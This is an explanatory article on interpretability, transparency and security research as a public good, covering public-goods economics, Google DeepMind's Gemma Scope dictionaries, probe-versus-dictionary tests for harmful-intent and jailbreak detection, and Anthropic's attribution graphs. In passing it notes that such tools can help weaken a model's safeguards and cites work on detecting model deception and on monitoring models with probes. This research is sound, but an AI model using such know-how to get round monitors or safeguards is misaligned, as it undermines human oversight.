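# Interpretability, transparency and security research on AI as a shared public good

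## What makes research on AI a public good

Some research on artificial intelligence (AI) explains how models work, opens their developers to scrutiny or protects the models from theft. Many people can use the results at once, including people who did not pay for them. Economists call such a result a public good, and they expect it to be underfunded because each potential funder can wait for someone else to pay. How well the label fits AI research depends on what the research produces and who holds the results.

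Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour in terms of its internal computation. Transparency means that outsiders can get information about a model, its training, its testing and its developer's conduct. Security means protecting models and the systems around them from theft, tampering and unauthorised use.

A company's chatbot might give worse medical advice to people who write in one dialect than to people who write in another. For transparency, the company could publish everything it knows, including its training data, code, test results and meeting minutes, but nobody inside or outside it would know why the model treats the two dialects differently. Interpretability research aims to find out. If a researcher at the company finds the reason and the company keeps it secret, there is interpretability without transparency. If a thief copies the model, security has failed, whatever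 the company understood or published.

Even full disclosure of a language model can leave people unable to understand it, because nobody writes these models line by line. A model consists mostly of weights, billions of learned numbers that determine what it does. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. When a user types a question, the model turns the text into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic with the weights, which stay the same from one question to the next. The numbers produced along the way, which differ with every input, are called activations. A person learns almost nothing from reading a raw list of weights or activations, so interpretability researchers look for features. A feature is a direction in the activations (a particular combination of those numbers rising together) that corresponds at least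 roughly to a concept a person would recognise, such as French text or an apology.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can run it on their own machines and inspect its weights and activations, which researchers call white-box access. Users of a closed model normally have black-box access, meaning they see only its inputs and outputs. Releasing the weights helps interpretability research but complicates security. It removes the risk of theft, but the developer can't recall the weights afterward. Several frontier developers, which build models at or near the highest current capability, keep the weights of their strongest models secret.

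### Rival and excludable goods

*The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the later argument about public goods to two properties in the economist Paul Samuelson's 1954 account. A public good is non-rival, meaning one party's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can readily keep others from using it. Goods can have both properties, only one, or neither, which gives four kinds of goods, and AI research involves all four.

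| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: an hour of computing time; an expert's working day | Common good: the hours volunteers spend answering questions about a free tool |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: an unpublished tool that one company uses in-house | Public good: a published method for finding features |

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), the most direct attempt to apply this economics to AI, uses the same grid. Its examples are an oil reserve (private), ocean fish stocks (common), satellite networks and academic journals (club) and a stable climate (public). A paper behind a paywall is as non-rival as a free one, and only the paywall makes it a club good instead of a public good.

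A good can move from one category to another without itself changing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of television, which a station can broadcast to everyone in range or send by cable only to subscribers. On this view, whether people can be excluded from a good depends on technology, not logic. A company can turn its interpretability tool from a club good into a public good in an afternoon by posting it online.

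The research also consumes private goods, so somebody has to pay for results that everyone may then use for free. A computer running an interpretability experiment can't be used to train a product at the same time, and a specialist who takes one job turns down another. Blomquist and colleagues classify computing infrastructure, research funding and specialised talent as private goods, and the resulting knowledge as a public good.

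### A project that nobody buys

Suppose a research project costs $30 billion and would benefit each of ten states by $5 billion. Together they would gain $50 billion, a net gain of $20 billion. But a state that paid for the project alone would spend $30 billion to gain $5 billion, so no state would fund it alone.

Suppose a project costs 30 and is worth 5 to each of ten states. If all ten split the bill, each pays 3 and comes out 2 ahead. But a state that refuses to pay still gets the full 5 if the others go ahead. Nine states would still gain by funding the project at 3.33 each, and so would seven at about 4.29 each, but six would only break even. Each state can hope to be one of the three that benefit without paying. If four or more act on that hope, the remaining states gain nothing by paying, so none has a reason to fund the project.

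Those who still gain from paying can do little about those who don't pay. They could threaten to stop, but the threat is weak because they would lose their own benefit. Within a country, the government solves this by taxing everyone. In the opening chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett stresses that no world government can do the same, so states must supply shared goods voluntarily.

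Barrett is less gloomy than the arithmetic might suggest. He writes B₁ for the largest gain any single state would get, B₂ for the next largest and so on, and C for the cost. The ten states are in the position

B₁ + B₂ + … + B₁₀ > C > B₁,

or 50 > 30 > 5. For a binary good, one that states either supply or don't, he thinks that supply is still likely in this position, provided the states coordinate their contributions. His examples include CERN, the European physics laboratory that governments set up by a treaty of 1953, and similar hopes lie behind proposals for a joint AI safety laboratory. He expects more trouble with continuous goods, where every contributor can quietly give a bit less.

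If one of the ten states gained 35 instead of 5, perhaps because its economy depends most on AI, it would pay the whole 30 itself and still come out 5 ahead. The other nine would each gain the same 5 without paying. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, called a group with such a member "privileged". Barrett gives the polio vaccine as a real example, because the United States had enough to gain to justify paying the whole cost.

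The states may still fund too little research. Suppose a second project also costs 30 but is worth half as much to each state, 17.5 to the large one and 2.5 to each of the others. Its total value is 40, so the ten states together should fund it. But the large state won't fund it alone, because 17.5 is less than the cost, so the group gets one project when it should have two.

Whoever funds the research also tends to get the project that suits them. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 the world's poorest people carried 90% of the burden of disease, while 10% of global research funds went to addressing that burden. AI research could be skewed in a similar way if a rich state paid for tools that inspect the models its own companies build, in its own language. Blomquist and colleagues expect something similar from great powers, which may set safety standards that benefit everyone but mainly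 serve themselves. They add that such moves, if uncoordinated, can feed a race and undo part of the benefit.

All of this assumes the figure of 50. If a project costs more than it is worth to the group, not funding it is no failure. The value of a better explanation of a model is much harder to estimate than that of a vaccine, and the theory of public goods gives a reason to expect underfunding but no figure for the right amount.

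### Best shots, weakest links and sums

The example treated the research as a single lump that anyone could buy. In practice many parties contribute, and a great deal depends on how their efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had nearly always assumed simple addition and that two other rules are common. If xᵢ is what party i contributes, the amount X that everyone enjoys may be

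- the sum, X = x₁ + x₂ + … (a summation good);
- the smallest contribution, X = min(x₁, x₂, …) (a weakest-link good);
- the largest contribution, X = max(x₁, x₂, …) (a best-shot good).

Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* illustrates each with an example. One country with a good rocket could deflect an asteroid for the whole planet. Smallpox survived until the last country had eliminated it, and the last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977. The climate responds to everyone's combined emissions.

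In AI, a new method for finding features in a model is close to a best-shot good, because once one team publishes it, a second team that finds a worse method adds little. Protecting weights against theft looks like a weakest-link good. If four companies hold models with the same dangerous skill and three guard the weights well, a thief will go to the fourth. A shared record of how models fail is a summation good, because each laboratory's reports add to it. Blomquist and colleagues classify such work in much the same way. They list formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) as a possible best-shot good and basic monitoring in every country that develops or deploys AI as a weakest-link good. Their example of a summation good is the joint development of safety assessment standards, where they worry that developers will move to whichever country stays out.

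The rule changes who has a reason to make an effort. Varian analyzed this for computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Let P be the probability that a system holds, which rises with effort at a diminishing rate. Each party gains v if the system holds and pays c for each unit of effort. A party that considers only its own gain adds effort until the expected benefit of one more unit equals its cost, or v × P′ = c, where P′ is the extra probability that unit brings. With n identical parties and a summation good, where efforts add up, the best outcome for the group is to continue until n × v × P′ = c, because all n parties benefit from each unit.

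A hypothetical example shows how wide the gap can be. Let P = 1 − e⁻ˣ, which rises from zero towards 1 at a slowing rate, and take ten parties with v = 4 and c = 1. Acting separately, they stop when the system has a 75% chance of holding, while the best level for the group is 97.5%. Adding more parties raises the best level, but the parties still stop at 75%.

When protection depends on the weakest link, the parties choose 75%, which is also the best they could do together. Raising the minimum requires all ten to add a unit, so the group's gain and cost are both ten times a single party's, and each party weighs gain against cost in the same proportion as the group does. But doing nothing is also stable if everyone expects the others to do nothing, because nobody gains by exceeding the lowest contribution. And 75% is a poor level of protection, even if it is the efficient one in this model,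 because strengthening every link costs so much.

Real parties differ in their benefits and costs. Varian shows that in the sum and best-shot cases, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work while the rest ride free. In the weakest-link case, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone. If the costs of effort vary from party to party, a weakest-link system also grows less reliable as more parties join, because any newcomer may be the least careful. This applies to model weights, since every additional company that reaches the frontier gives thieves another target, and the companies already there can't fix its security.

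Hirshleifer concluded that, in general, weakest-link goods are underprovided less than goods that depend on the sum of contributions, and best-shot goods are underprovided more. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the theory in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, with participants contributing in sequence under each of the three rules. They report strong confirmation of its prediction that free riding is lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule.

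This is compatible with the asteroid example, a best-shot good that Resources expects some country to supply without any help, because survival is worth more to one large country than any rocket costs. That makes the world a privileged group for asteroid defense. Where no single party gains that much, each waits for the most motivated one to act. Interpretability probably includes both kinds of case. A developer that wants to fix its own product has a commercial reason to understand it, and some methods will come from that without public money. It has much less reason to build a tool that an outside auditor could use to expose its failings.

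The right remedy also depends on the rule. Barrett thinks a treaty can help with summation goods but may be the wrong instrument for weakest-link goods, which need everybody to take part. Varian reaches a related result for domestic law. For a summation good, a court can make the party that could have prevented a failure most cheaply pay for the harm. For a weakest-link good, that isn't enough in general, and the law needs a standard of care that each party must meet to escape liability. For the theft of model weights, that would mean a minimum level of protection at every company that holds a dangerous model.

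### Is AI safety a global public good?

Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 called AI safety a global public good. Blomquist and colleagues examine whether that description is accurate. Their argument has two distinct parts.

Research that makes a catastrophic AI failure less likely is a public good partly because it makes people in every country safer, and no one can restrict that safety to paying customers. A developer that does this research pays for it but receives only a small part of the benefit, so it is tempted to spend too little. States face the same temptation with higher stakes, since each may fear that a rival will cut safety spending and put the money into offensive capability.

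The other strand concerns knowledge, and interpretability is one of their main examples. They argue that advances in interpretability techniques produce knowledge that a company may restrict for a while through intellectual property, but that eventually influences practice across the field. They point to AI researchers' habit of posting papers freely and releasing code.

The first strand is stronger than the second because it rests on how harm spreads, which no company can change, rather than on a habit. Blomquist and colleagues partly concede this when they distinguish the core good, safe AI systems, from the tools that help produce it, and acknowledge that the tools may be excludable or rival.

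The idea of a public good can be stretched too far. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?*, praised its account of shared goods but objected to its argument that protecting human rights is one of them because people everywhere suffer in sympathy with victims. Anomaly replied that, by this reasoning, hiding a massacre would work as well as preventing one and would cost less. He wanted to reserve the framework for outcomes that everyone can recognise as beneficial, whatever their moral views. Some entries in Blomquist and colleagues' list of possible AI public goods, such as human autonomy and dignity, would be hard to justify by that test. A method for detecting a hidden fault in a model passes it more easily. Transparency falls in between, because it leaves a developer with something to hide worse off.

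Blomquist and colleagues raise three difficulties themselves. The first is that when all of humanity shares a duty, no one may act on it. A handful of companies and states build the most capable models, and by ordinary moral standards they should make those models safe. Talk of global goods might give them an excuse not to. Blomquist and colleagues would rather start with national rules and develop international ones from them, as happened with nuclear power. The accident at Three Mile Island led to changes in American practice, which later fed into international standards.

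The definition of a public good doesn't require everyone to contribute equally. In Varian's summation case, where security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the efficient fine falls entirely on the party that can reduce the danger at the lowest cost. For a fault inside a model, that will usually be its developer. A harder problem is that a company that has to give away its safety findings may look for fewer of them. Blomquist and colleagues recognize this risk and call for incentives to maintain private funding, but they don't settle on any.

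The second difficulty is that safety work can also make models more capable, which they call the "safety-capability paradox". Interpretability is again their example. Understanding a model better might help an overseer spot trouble and also help an engineer build something stronger and riskier. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they list tools for auditing and explaining AI behaviour among the kinds of work that can clearly be separated from capabilities, and their closing recommendations include interpretability tools in that group.

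They don't reconcile the two passages. Perhaps both are right about different results. A classifier that flags one kind of harmful request is of little use to anyone who wants a stronger model, while a discovery about how models store knowledge could be very useful. If so, the label "interpretability" is too broad to decide what a state can safely share, and somebody has to assess each result. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) takes up that question for states that distrust each other. The case for public money is also weaker where interpretability improves a product, because the developer already has a reason to pay for it. Research that helps only the people checking AI systems is the most likely to be underfunded.

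The third difficulty Blomquist and colleagues raise is fairness to poorer countries, which did little to create the risk and may fear that safety requirements will slow their development. They compare this to the climate negotiations, where the same fear led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". They also report the criticism that the language of global public goods can be used to present rules written by the powerful as a common interest.

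A published method is free to a university in Nairobi and to one in California. But the computers and expertise needed to run it on a large model are private goods, and California has more of both. Although the method is formally non-excludable, most of the world still can't use it. A policy that stops at open publication therefore mostly serves those who already have the computers.

A further objection is that knowledge itself can be kept private. A company doesn't need a patent to do this; it can simply not publish. An unpublished interpretability tool that staff use on an unreleased model is a club good available only to that company. Blomquist and colleagues rely on open habits that they say were "historically" the norm, but a company with a commercial lead or a security concern has good reason to drop them. They acknowledge that states might keep safety tools private to preserve an advantage,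 and firms might do the same.

The distinction between the core good and the tools partly holds up against this objection. If a company's secret tool catches a dangerous fault before release, people everywhere gain from the safer model, even if they never hear of the tool. But other developers can't use it on their own models and may spend scarce computing time and talent reinventing it. A regulator who wants to know whether the tool worked, or whether staff acted on what it found, has to take the company's word for it.

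## Released dictionaries of model features: Gemma Scope

In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of dictionaries that break down the activations of its open-weight Gemma 2 models into features. In December 2025, it released a larger set for the newer Gemma 3 models. Few universities could afford to train such dictionaries, but Google DeepMind has made these a public good by letting anyone download them for free.

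The dictionaries' usefulness is uncertain. Between the two releases, Google DeepMind's own researchers found that a method requiring far less computation was better at spotting harmful requests than the dictionaries were, and they made basic research on dictionaries a lower priority.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is a single unit in a layer of the model, and its output is one of the numbers that make up the activations. Neurons are often polysemantic, which means that the texts that make a given neuron fire have nothing in common. Researchers therefore often can't interpret a neuron by collecting those texts and naming it after what they share.

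*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is still a hypothesis. A layer with 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 perpendicular directions, but the model may need to represent many more concepts. It can fit them in if the directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap does little harm as long as the concepts seldom occur together.

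Suppose a layer has two neurons and the model tracks three concepts. French text pushes the activations in the direction (1, 0), medical text in the direction (0, 1) and apologies in the direction (0.6, 0.8). At a strength of 5, French text gives the activations (5, 0), medical text gives (0, 5) and an apology gives (3, 4). Neuron 1 fires for both French text and apologies, and neuron 2 fires for both medical text and apologies, so each concept corresponds to a direction rather than to a single neuron.

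### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to learn such directions from examples. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe the version that Google DeepMind uses. It takes the activations x and computes a much longer list of numbers f, nearly all of them zero:

f = JumpReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

It then uses that list to rebuild the activations as closely as it can:

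x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the lists of constants b_enc and b_dec. Each column of W_dec is one direction, and the columns form the dictionary. Each number in f is the amount of one direction in the mixture. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. Each direction has its own learned threshold.

The training minimises

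‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is λ times the number of nonzero entries in f. Without this penalty, the network could rebuild the activations from a blend of thousands of directions, which would be no easier to interpret than the neurons. Training works by following slopes, but the count changes in whole steps, so Lieberum and colleagues use an approximate slope to train the thresholds. Nobody labels any text or tells the network which concepts to look for.

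In the two-neuron example, suppose a sparse autoencoder has the three correct directions, constants of zero and a threshold of 4.5 for every feature, and its input is the apology, (3, 4). The encoder takes the dot product of this input with each direction, which gives 3 for French, 4 for medicine and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for apology. Only apology passes its threshold, so f = (0, 0, 5). Multiplying the apology direction by 5 gives exactly (3, 4).

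If λ is 1, the correct reading has the lowest loss, 0 + 1 = 1. Without the thresholds, all three directions would be active, the reconstruction would be (6, 8) and the loss would be 25 + 3 = 28. A mixture of 3 parts French and 4 parts medicine also reconstructs (3, 4) perfectly, but it uses two directions, so its loss is 2.

The autoencoder can misread activations. A French medical text, with French at strength 3 and medicine at strength 4, produces the same activations as the apology, so the autoencoder would mistake it for one. A faint trace of French, (3, 0), would not pass any threshold, so the autoencoder would miss it. Exact matches like the first are less likely in a real layer, which has far more than two dimensions, but Lieberum and colleagues list missed features and false combinations among the method's open problems. For the same reason, they call the learned directions "latents"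 and reserve "feature" for whatever concepts the model uses.

A latent also comes without a name. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated test of whether a latent has a clear meaning. A language model reads some passages on which the latent fires and some on which it doesn't, and writes an explanation. A model then gets only that explanation and a shuffled set of passages, and has to pick out the ones on which the latent fires. Latents that fire rarely tend to score better on this test.

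### What Google DeepMind paid for

Before Gemma Scope, researchers outside industry could do little with sparse autoencoders on modern models. Much of the earlier work covered a single layer, and several of the larger efforts used proprietary models that outsiders couldn't inspect. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders at three places in every layer of two models.

| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
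|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, plus a few layers of the 27-billion model | Gemma 3 in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version |
| Sparse autoencoders | More than 400, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity | About 4,500 in the basic set |
| Cost | Over 20% of the computation that went into training GPT-3; about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk | Over 1 trillion trained parameters; about 110 petabytes of data |
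| Licence | CC-BY-4.0 | CC-BY-4.0 |

The figure of 4,500 comes from the release plan in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, which gives four dictionaries for each of three places in every layer of ten models. There are two models of each size, and the five sizes have 188 layers between them, so the total is 188 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 4,512. This count excludes the larger dictionaries for selected layers and several other kinds of tool. One of these, the transcoder, imitates a step of the model's computation instead of rebuilding its activations at one point. Researchers use transcoders to draw attribution graphs, diagrams of which features influenced which others in producing one output.

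Storage was a large part of the cost. The autoencoders learn from activations recorded while the model processes billions of words, and Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes to store the activations from one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model. They still judged storing them to be at least ten times cheaper than running the model again to regenerate them.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes the second release as, to the company's knowledge, the largest open-source release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory. The release is close to a best-shot good, and one company was willing to pay for all of it, just as the United States government paid for GPS, which anyone can use for free.

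Google can expect to benefit from the release, because both technical papers end with a list of open problems, and outsiders who solve them do research on Google's models that Google doesn't have to pay for. But the licence lets anyone, including competitors, use the dictionaries as long as they give credit. Google released Gemma 2 under its own, more restrictive terms, and a dictionary is of little use without the model it describes.

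### Who can use the dictionaries

Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts interactive demos of both releases, where visitors can type a sentence and see which latents activate, without downloading anything. Google DeepMind's illustration of the second release uses a chat model that normally responds, when asked about its preferences, that it has none. With a set of "pirate" features turned on, it responds that it enjoys plundering for treasure. Researchers call this steering, which means changing activations along chosen directions while the model runs.

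The model card for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* gives a few lines of code that load a dictionary through SAELens, a software library. Google DeepMind says researchers used the first release to study why models state falsehoods, to try to identify secrets that a model knows, and to look for safer ways to train models.

A regulator with a small budget could therefore have its staff study the inside of a working language model in a browser and check published claims about Gemma for itself. It couldn't use the same dictionaries on a rival company's model, or on Gemini, Google's flagship, because a dictionary describes the activations of the model it came from, and other models generally use different directions. Lieberum and colleagues found that dictionaries from a base version of Gemma 2 worked almost as well on its chat version, so they can remain useful after some further training. A published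 method can stay useful across generations of models, but each new generation needs new dictionaries, so Google DeepMind had to pay for another set for Gemma 3.

The dictionaries also work better for some languages than others. Lieberum and colleagues replaced Gemma 2's activations with the dictionaries' reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Among the kinds of text they tested, its predictions worsened least on mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They suspect this is because the training text was mostly English. Although anyone can download the dictionaries for free, an agency that works in Estonian would get a less accurate picture of the model than one that works in English.

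Like other interpretability tools, released dictionaries can also help people who want to weaken a model's safeguards.

### The test against probes

When Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first release, it hoped that outsiders would find real applications, such as tackling hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training). Researchers have to compare dictionaries with simpler methods, most commonly the probe, to judge whether they help with such work.

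A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results, and flags the text if the total is high enough. Training a probe requires labelled examples, such as a few thousand requests sorted into harmful and harmless, but it takes little compute and needs no dictionary.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a comparison of classifiers on the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. The classifiers had to detect harmful intent in a user's request, whether or not the model went on to refuse. The researchers used 4,046 requests for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for a harder test with different datasets and unfamiliar jailbreaks. To keep the classifiers from just reacting to alarming words, they wrapped some harmful requests in harmless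 tasks, such as counting the words in the text.

The researchers expected dictionaries to do well on the harder test. A classifier limited to a few latents should have to rely on the concepts that matter, while one that uses every activation might pick up chance patterns in the training data.

Instead, the linear probe did better. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and validation and over 0.999 on the harder test. A classifier using the single best latent did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Classifiers using about 20 latents fitted it well, but they lost more accuracy than the linear probe when the jailbreaks changed. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed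 only about half the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the dictionaries' reconstructions instead of the original activations. On the harder test, this lowered performance by 0.048, or by 0.039 with dictionaries whose training included chat data. So the reconstructions had lost some of the information about harmful intent, much as the reconstruction in the two-neuron example lost the faint trace of French.

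The linear probe was nearly perfect, so this task could not have shown a large advantage for dictionaries. The dictionaries could still have matched the probe, but they did clearly worse. The researchers had built their careers partly on dictionaries and wanted them to work, which makes the result easier to believe.

They offered several explanations. "Harmful intent" might be a loose human category that no small set of the model's concepts matches. The model might have a clean concept that the dictionary failed to learn, or learned in pieces. Or the dictionary might contain the misleading patterns just as clearly as the useful ones, so using fewer latents wouldn't favour the useful ones. Better dictionaries would fix some of these problems but not the first.

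### How far the negative results reach

One test on one model wouldn't settle much, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, covering many datasets and difficult conditions. According to Smith and colleagues' summary, classifiers built on latents won on individual datasets only rarely, mainly where many of the labels were wrong and perhaps where data was scarce.

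A method that usually performs worse than others could still be useful where they fail, so *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also compared a toolkit of standard methods with the same toolkit plus dictionaries. Adding dictionaries brought no consistent improvement. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this paper and the Google DeepMind study, so the two aren't fully independent.

The paper's follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that dictionaries repeatedly looked promising until the researchers put serious work into a simpler method, and then the advantage disappeared. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that the positive results in the literature, such as removing bias from a classifier, each came from a single example and was compared with alternatives of varying quality.

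Smith and colleagues cite similar disappointing results from other groups. Farrell and colleagues found that dictionaries did poorly at making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and Wu and colleagues, who built the AxBench benchmark, got negative results on steering. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that linear probes detected it better than dictionaries did. In at least one case, however, dictionaries had a slight advantage. Bricken and colleagues found this in work on misuse of biology, when they took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Smith and colleagues tried the same method on harmful intent and gained little.

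None of these tests can show directly whether a dictionary contains the model's real features, because nobody has a list of those. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) got around this by using artificial data made from known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. In the two-neuron example, French and medicine together rebuild an apology perfectly, so a dictionary with no entry for apologies can still have no reconstruction error. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter, so the 7–9% shouldn't be read as a score for Gemma Scope. The result does show that good reconstruction, which developers had been using as a main measure of progress, is weak evidence of good features.

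### The case for discovery

Unlike a probe, which finds only what somebody has thought to look for, a dictionary needs no labels, so it might find something nobody expected. Most people who still defend dictionaries base their case on this difference.

The Google DeepMind study contains an example. The team took its harmful requests from one collection and its harmless ones from another. One of the latents that best separated the two seemed to detect question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. A classifier could have scored well by treating every question as safe. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the main comparison. The linear probe outperformed the dictionary in that comparison, but partly because the dictionary had helped them clean the data. They doubted they would have noticed the flaw with linear probes alone.

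Dictionaries are a convenient way to inspect data, but a simpler method can also find such flaws. Kantamneni and colleagues found them by running a linear probe over a large body of ordinary text and reading the highest-scoring passages. Smith and colleagues thought this would probably have worked for them too.

For the public, though, this may be the most valuable use of a released dictionary. Because the flaw was in the data, people can find it using a model other than the one a company plans to train. The developer of a closed model, or an auditor who has its training data but not its weights, could run that data through Gemma with a free dictionary and look for the same kinds of mistake.

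In an online discussion of the negative results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect dictionary might not make a classifier with few latents better at handling new jailbreaks. He said the experiment really tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the dictionary is. He thought the results were stronger evidence against interpretability in general than against dictionaries. A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that people need to detect harmful intent, and that a large gap means the dictionary didn't find the right concept, for whatever reason. He added that he had changed his mind because of many failed attempts, not because of this one.

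The two disagree more about what dictionaries are for than about the experiment. Current dictionaries are far from a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts, and Marks accepted that people who had hoped for one should change their minds. He had always treated dictionaries as a rough way to group activations, and their faults matter less for that purpose.

Marks would prefer a test in which a person has a role. In work with other colleagues, he had taken a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and had learned to rely on gender, used a dictionary to find the latents related to gender, and switched them off. Unlike a linear probe for gender, this method doesn't need examples that break the correlation between gender and profession, which is an advantage when such examples are hard to get. But deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked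 well, and Marks conceded that the task had been easier than he thought. He still expects harder cases, such as telling whether a model gives the answer it believes or the one it thinks a person wants to hear. Another participant doubted that this problem would come up often, since anyone willing to put so much effort into interpretability could put it into collecting data.

### The pragmatic turn

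Smith and colleagues concluded more generally that they should take what they call a pragmatic approach to research, which means starting from a task that people care about, trying the simplest methods first, and keeping a more elaborate tool only if it does something the simple ones can't. The alternative is to assume that a model has a true set of concepts and try to recover them all. They planned to move on to other subjects, such as comparing a model before and after a change in training. They still thought dictionaries were useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, but suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

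The second release came nine months later. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has given basic research on such tools lower priority but hopes the community will still find them useful. The release reflects the criticism. Every dictionary for a base model has a counterpart trained further on chats, and the team used a newer training method that reduces some known faults. McDougall and colleagues ask outsiders to find practical tasks on which dictionaries can compete with simple methods, and say they are less excited about new designs.

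These dictionaries are in an awkward position as a public good, because the most expensive tools in the field came from one company whose own specialists no longer expect them to transform the field. Google has no obligation to make a set for its next models, and a university that has built its research on these dictionaries can't easily pay for a replacement. A government could pay, but the evidence so far gives it little reason to spend that much on dictionaries alone. It would do better to fund demanding comparisons like those of Kantamneni and colleagues first, since they cost much less and show every later funder what is worth buying.

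Probes need less public money because they are cheap. Smith and colleagues expected that developers could already use them to monitor frontier models for unsafe behaviour at low cost. The method is public, but it requires white-box access, which only the developer of a closed model has. An auditor can reproduce the method on Gemma in an afternoon but cannot tell whether a company runs such a monitor on its product, or what the monitor catches.

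## Tracing how a model reaches one answer: attribution graphs

A feature dictionary can show that a model represented Texas while processing a question, but not whether that representation affected the answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for finding this out, called circuit tracing. It produces an attribution graph, which maps how features influenced one another.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method for producing attribution graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Two months later, Anthropic released free software for drawing these graphs for open-weight models, but not for Claude.

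### A more readable stand-in

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its attention layers move information between token positions, and its multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position. Every layer reads a running total of activations and adds its output to that total. A single neuron in an MLP can respond to several unrelated things, so Anthropic trained a more readable substitute for the MLPs and kept the attention layers unchanged.

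The substitute is a transcoder, which takes what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out. Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_k is the running total at layer k, the features there have strengths

a_k = JumpReLU(W_k x_k),

and the predicted MLP output is the sum of what the features at layer k and all earlier layers send to it:

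ŷ_k = D_1→k a_1 + D_2→k a_2 + … + D_k→k a_k.

Training sets the matrices W and D so that ŷ_k comes close to the real output at every layer, with a penalty for using many features at once.

Letting features write to several layers shortens the explanation. On a prompt asking for the country that goes with Copenhagen as Croatia goes with Zagreb, transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders merged these into features in the first layer. But they hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other, and if the original model contains that loop, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model works.

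The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Ameisen and colleagues tested this kind of transcoder by substituting it for the MLPs in a smaller research model with 18 layers. The modified model's top choice of next token matched the original's half the time. Although the test left out easy tokens, a substitute that produces a different top choice this often can't explain the original model.

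The researchers therefore correct the substitute for each prompt. They run the original model, record its attention patterns and the error in each predicted MLP output, and add these errors back as fixed quantities called error nodes. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near one point, where the approximation matches the curve at that point but becomes less accurate farther away.

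### From one prompt to a graph

Once the researchers have frozen the attention patterns, the input to each feature is a simple sum. The contribution of an earlier feature s to a later feature t is

A = a_s × w,

where a_s is how active s is and w is the strength of the connection on this prompt. Suppose a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 5. A Texas feature active at 6 with a connection of 0.5 contributes 3, a "say a capital" feature active at 4 with a connection of 0.5 contributes 2, and an error node contributes 1. The total is 6, so the feature fires. Without Texas the total would be 3 and the feature would stay off.

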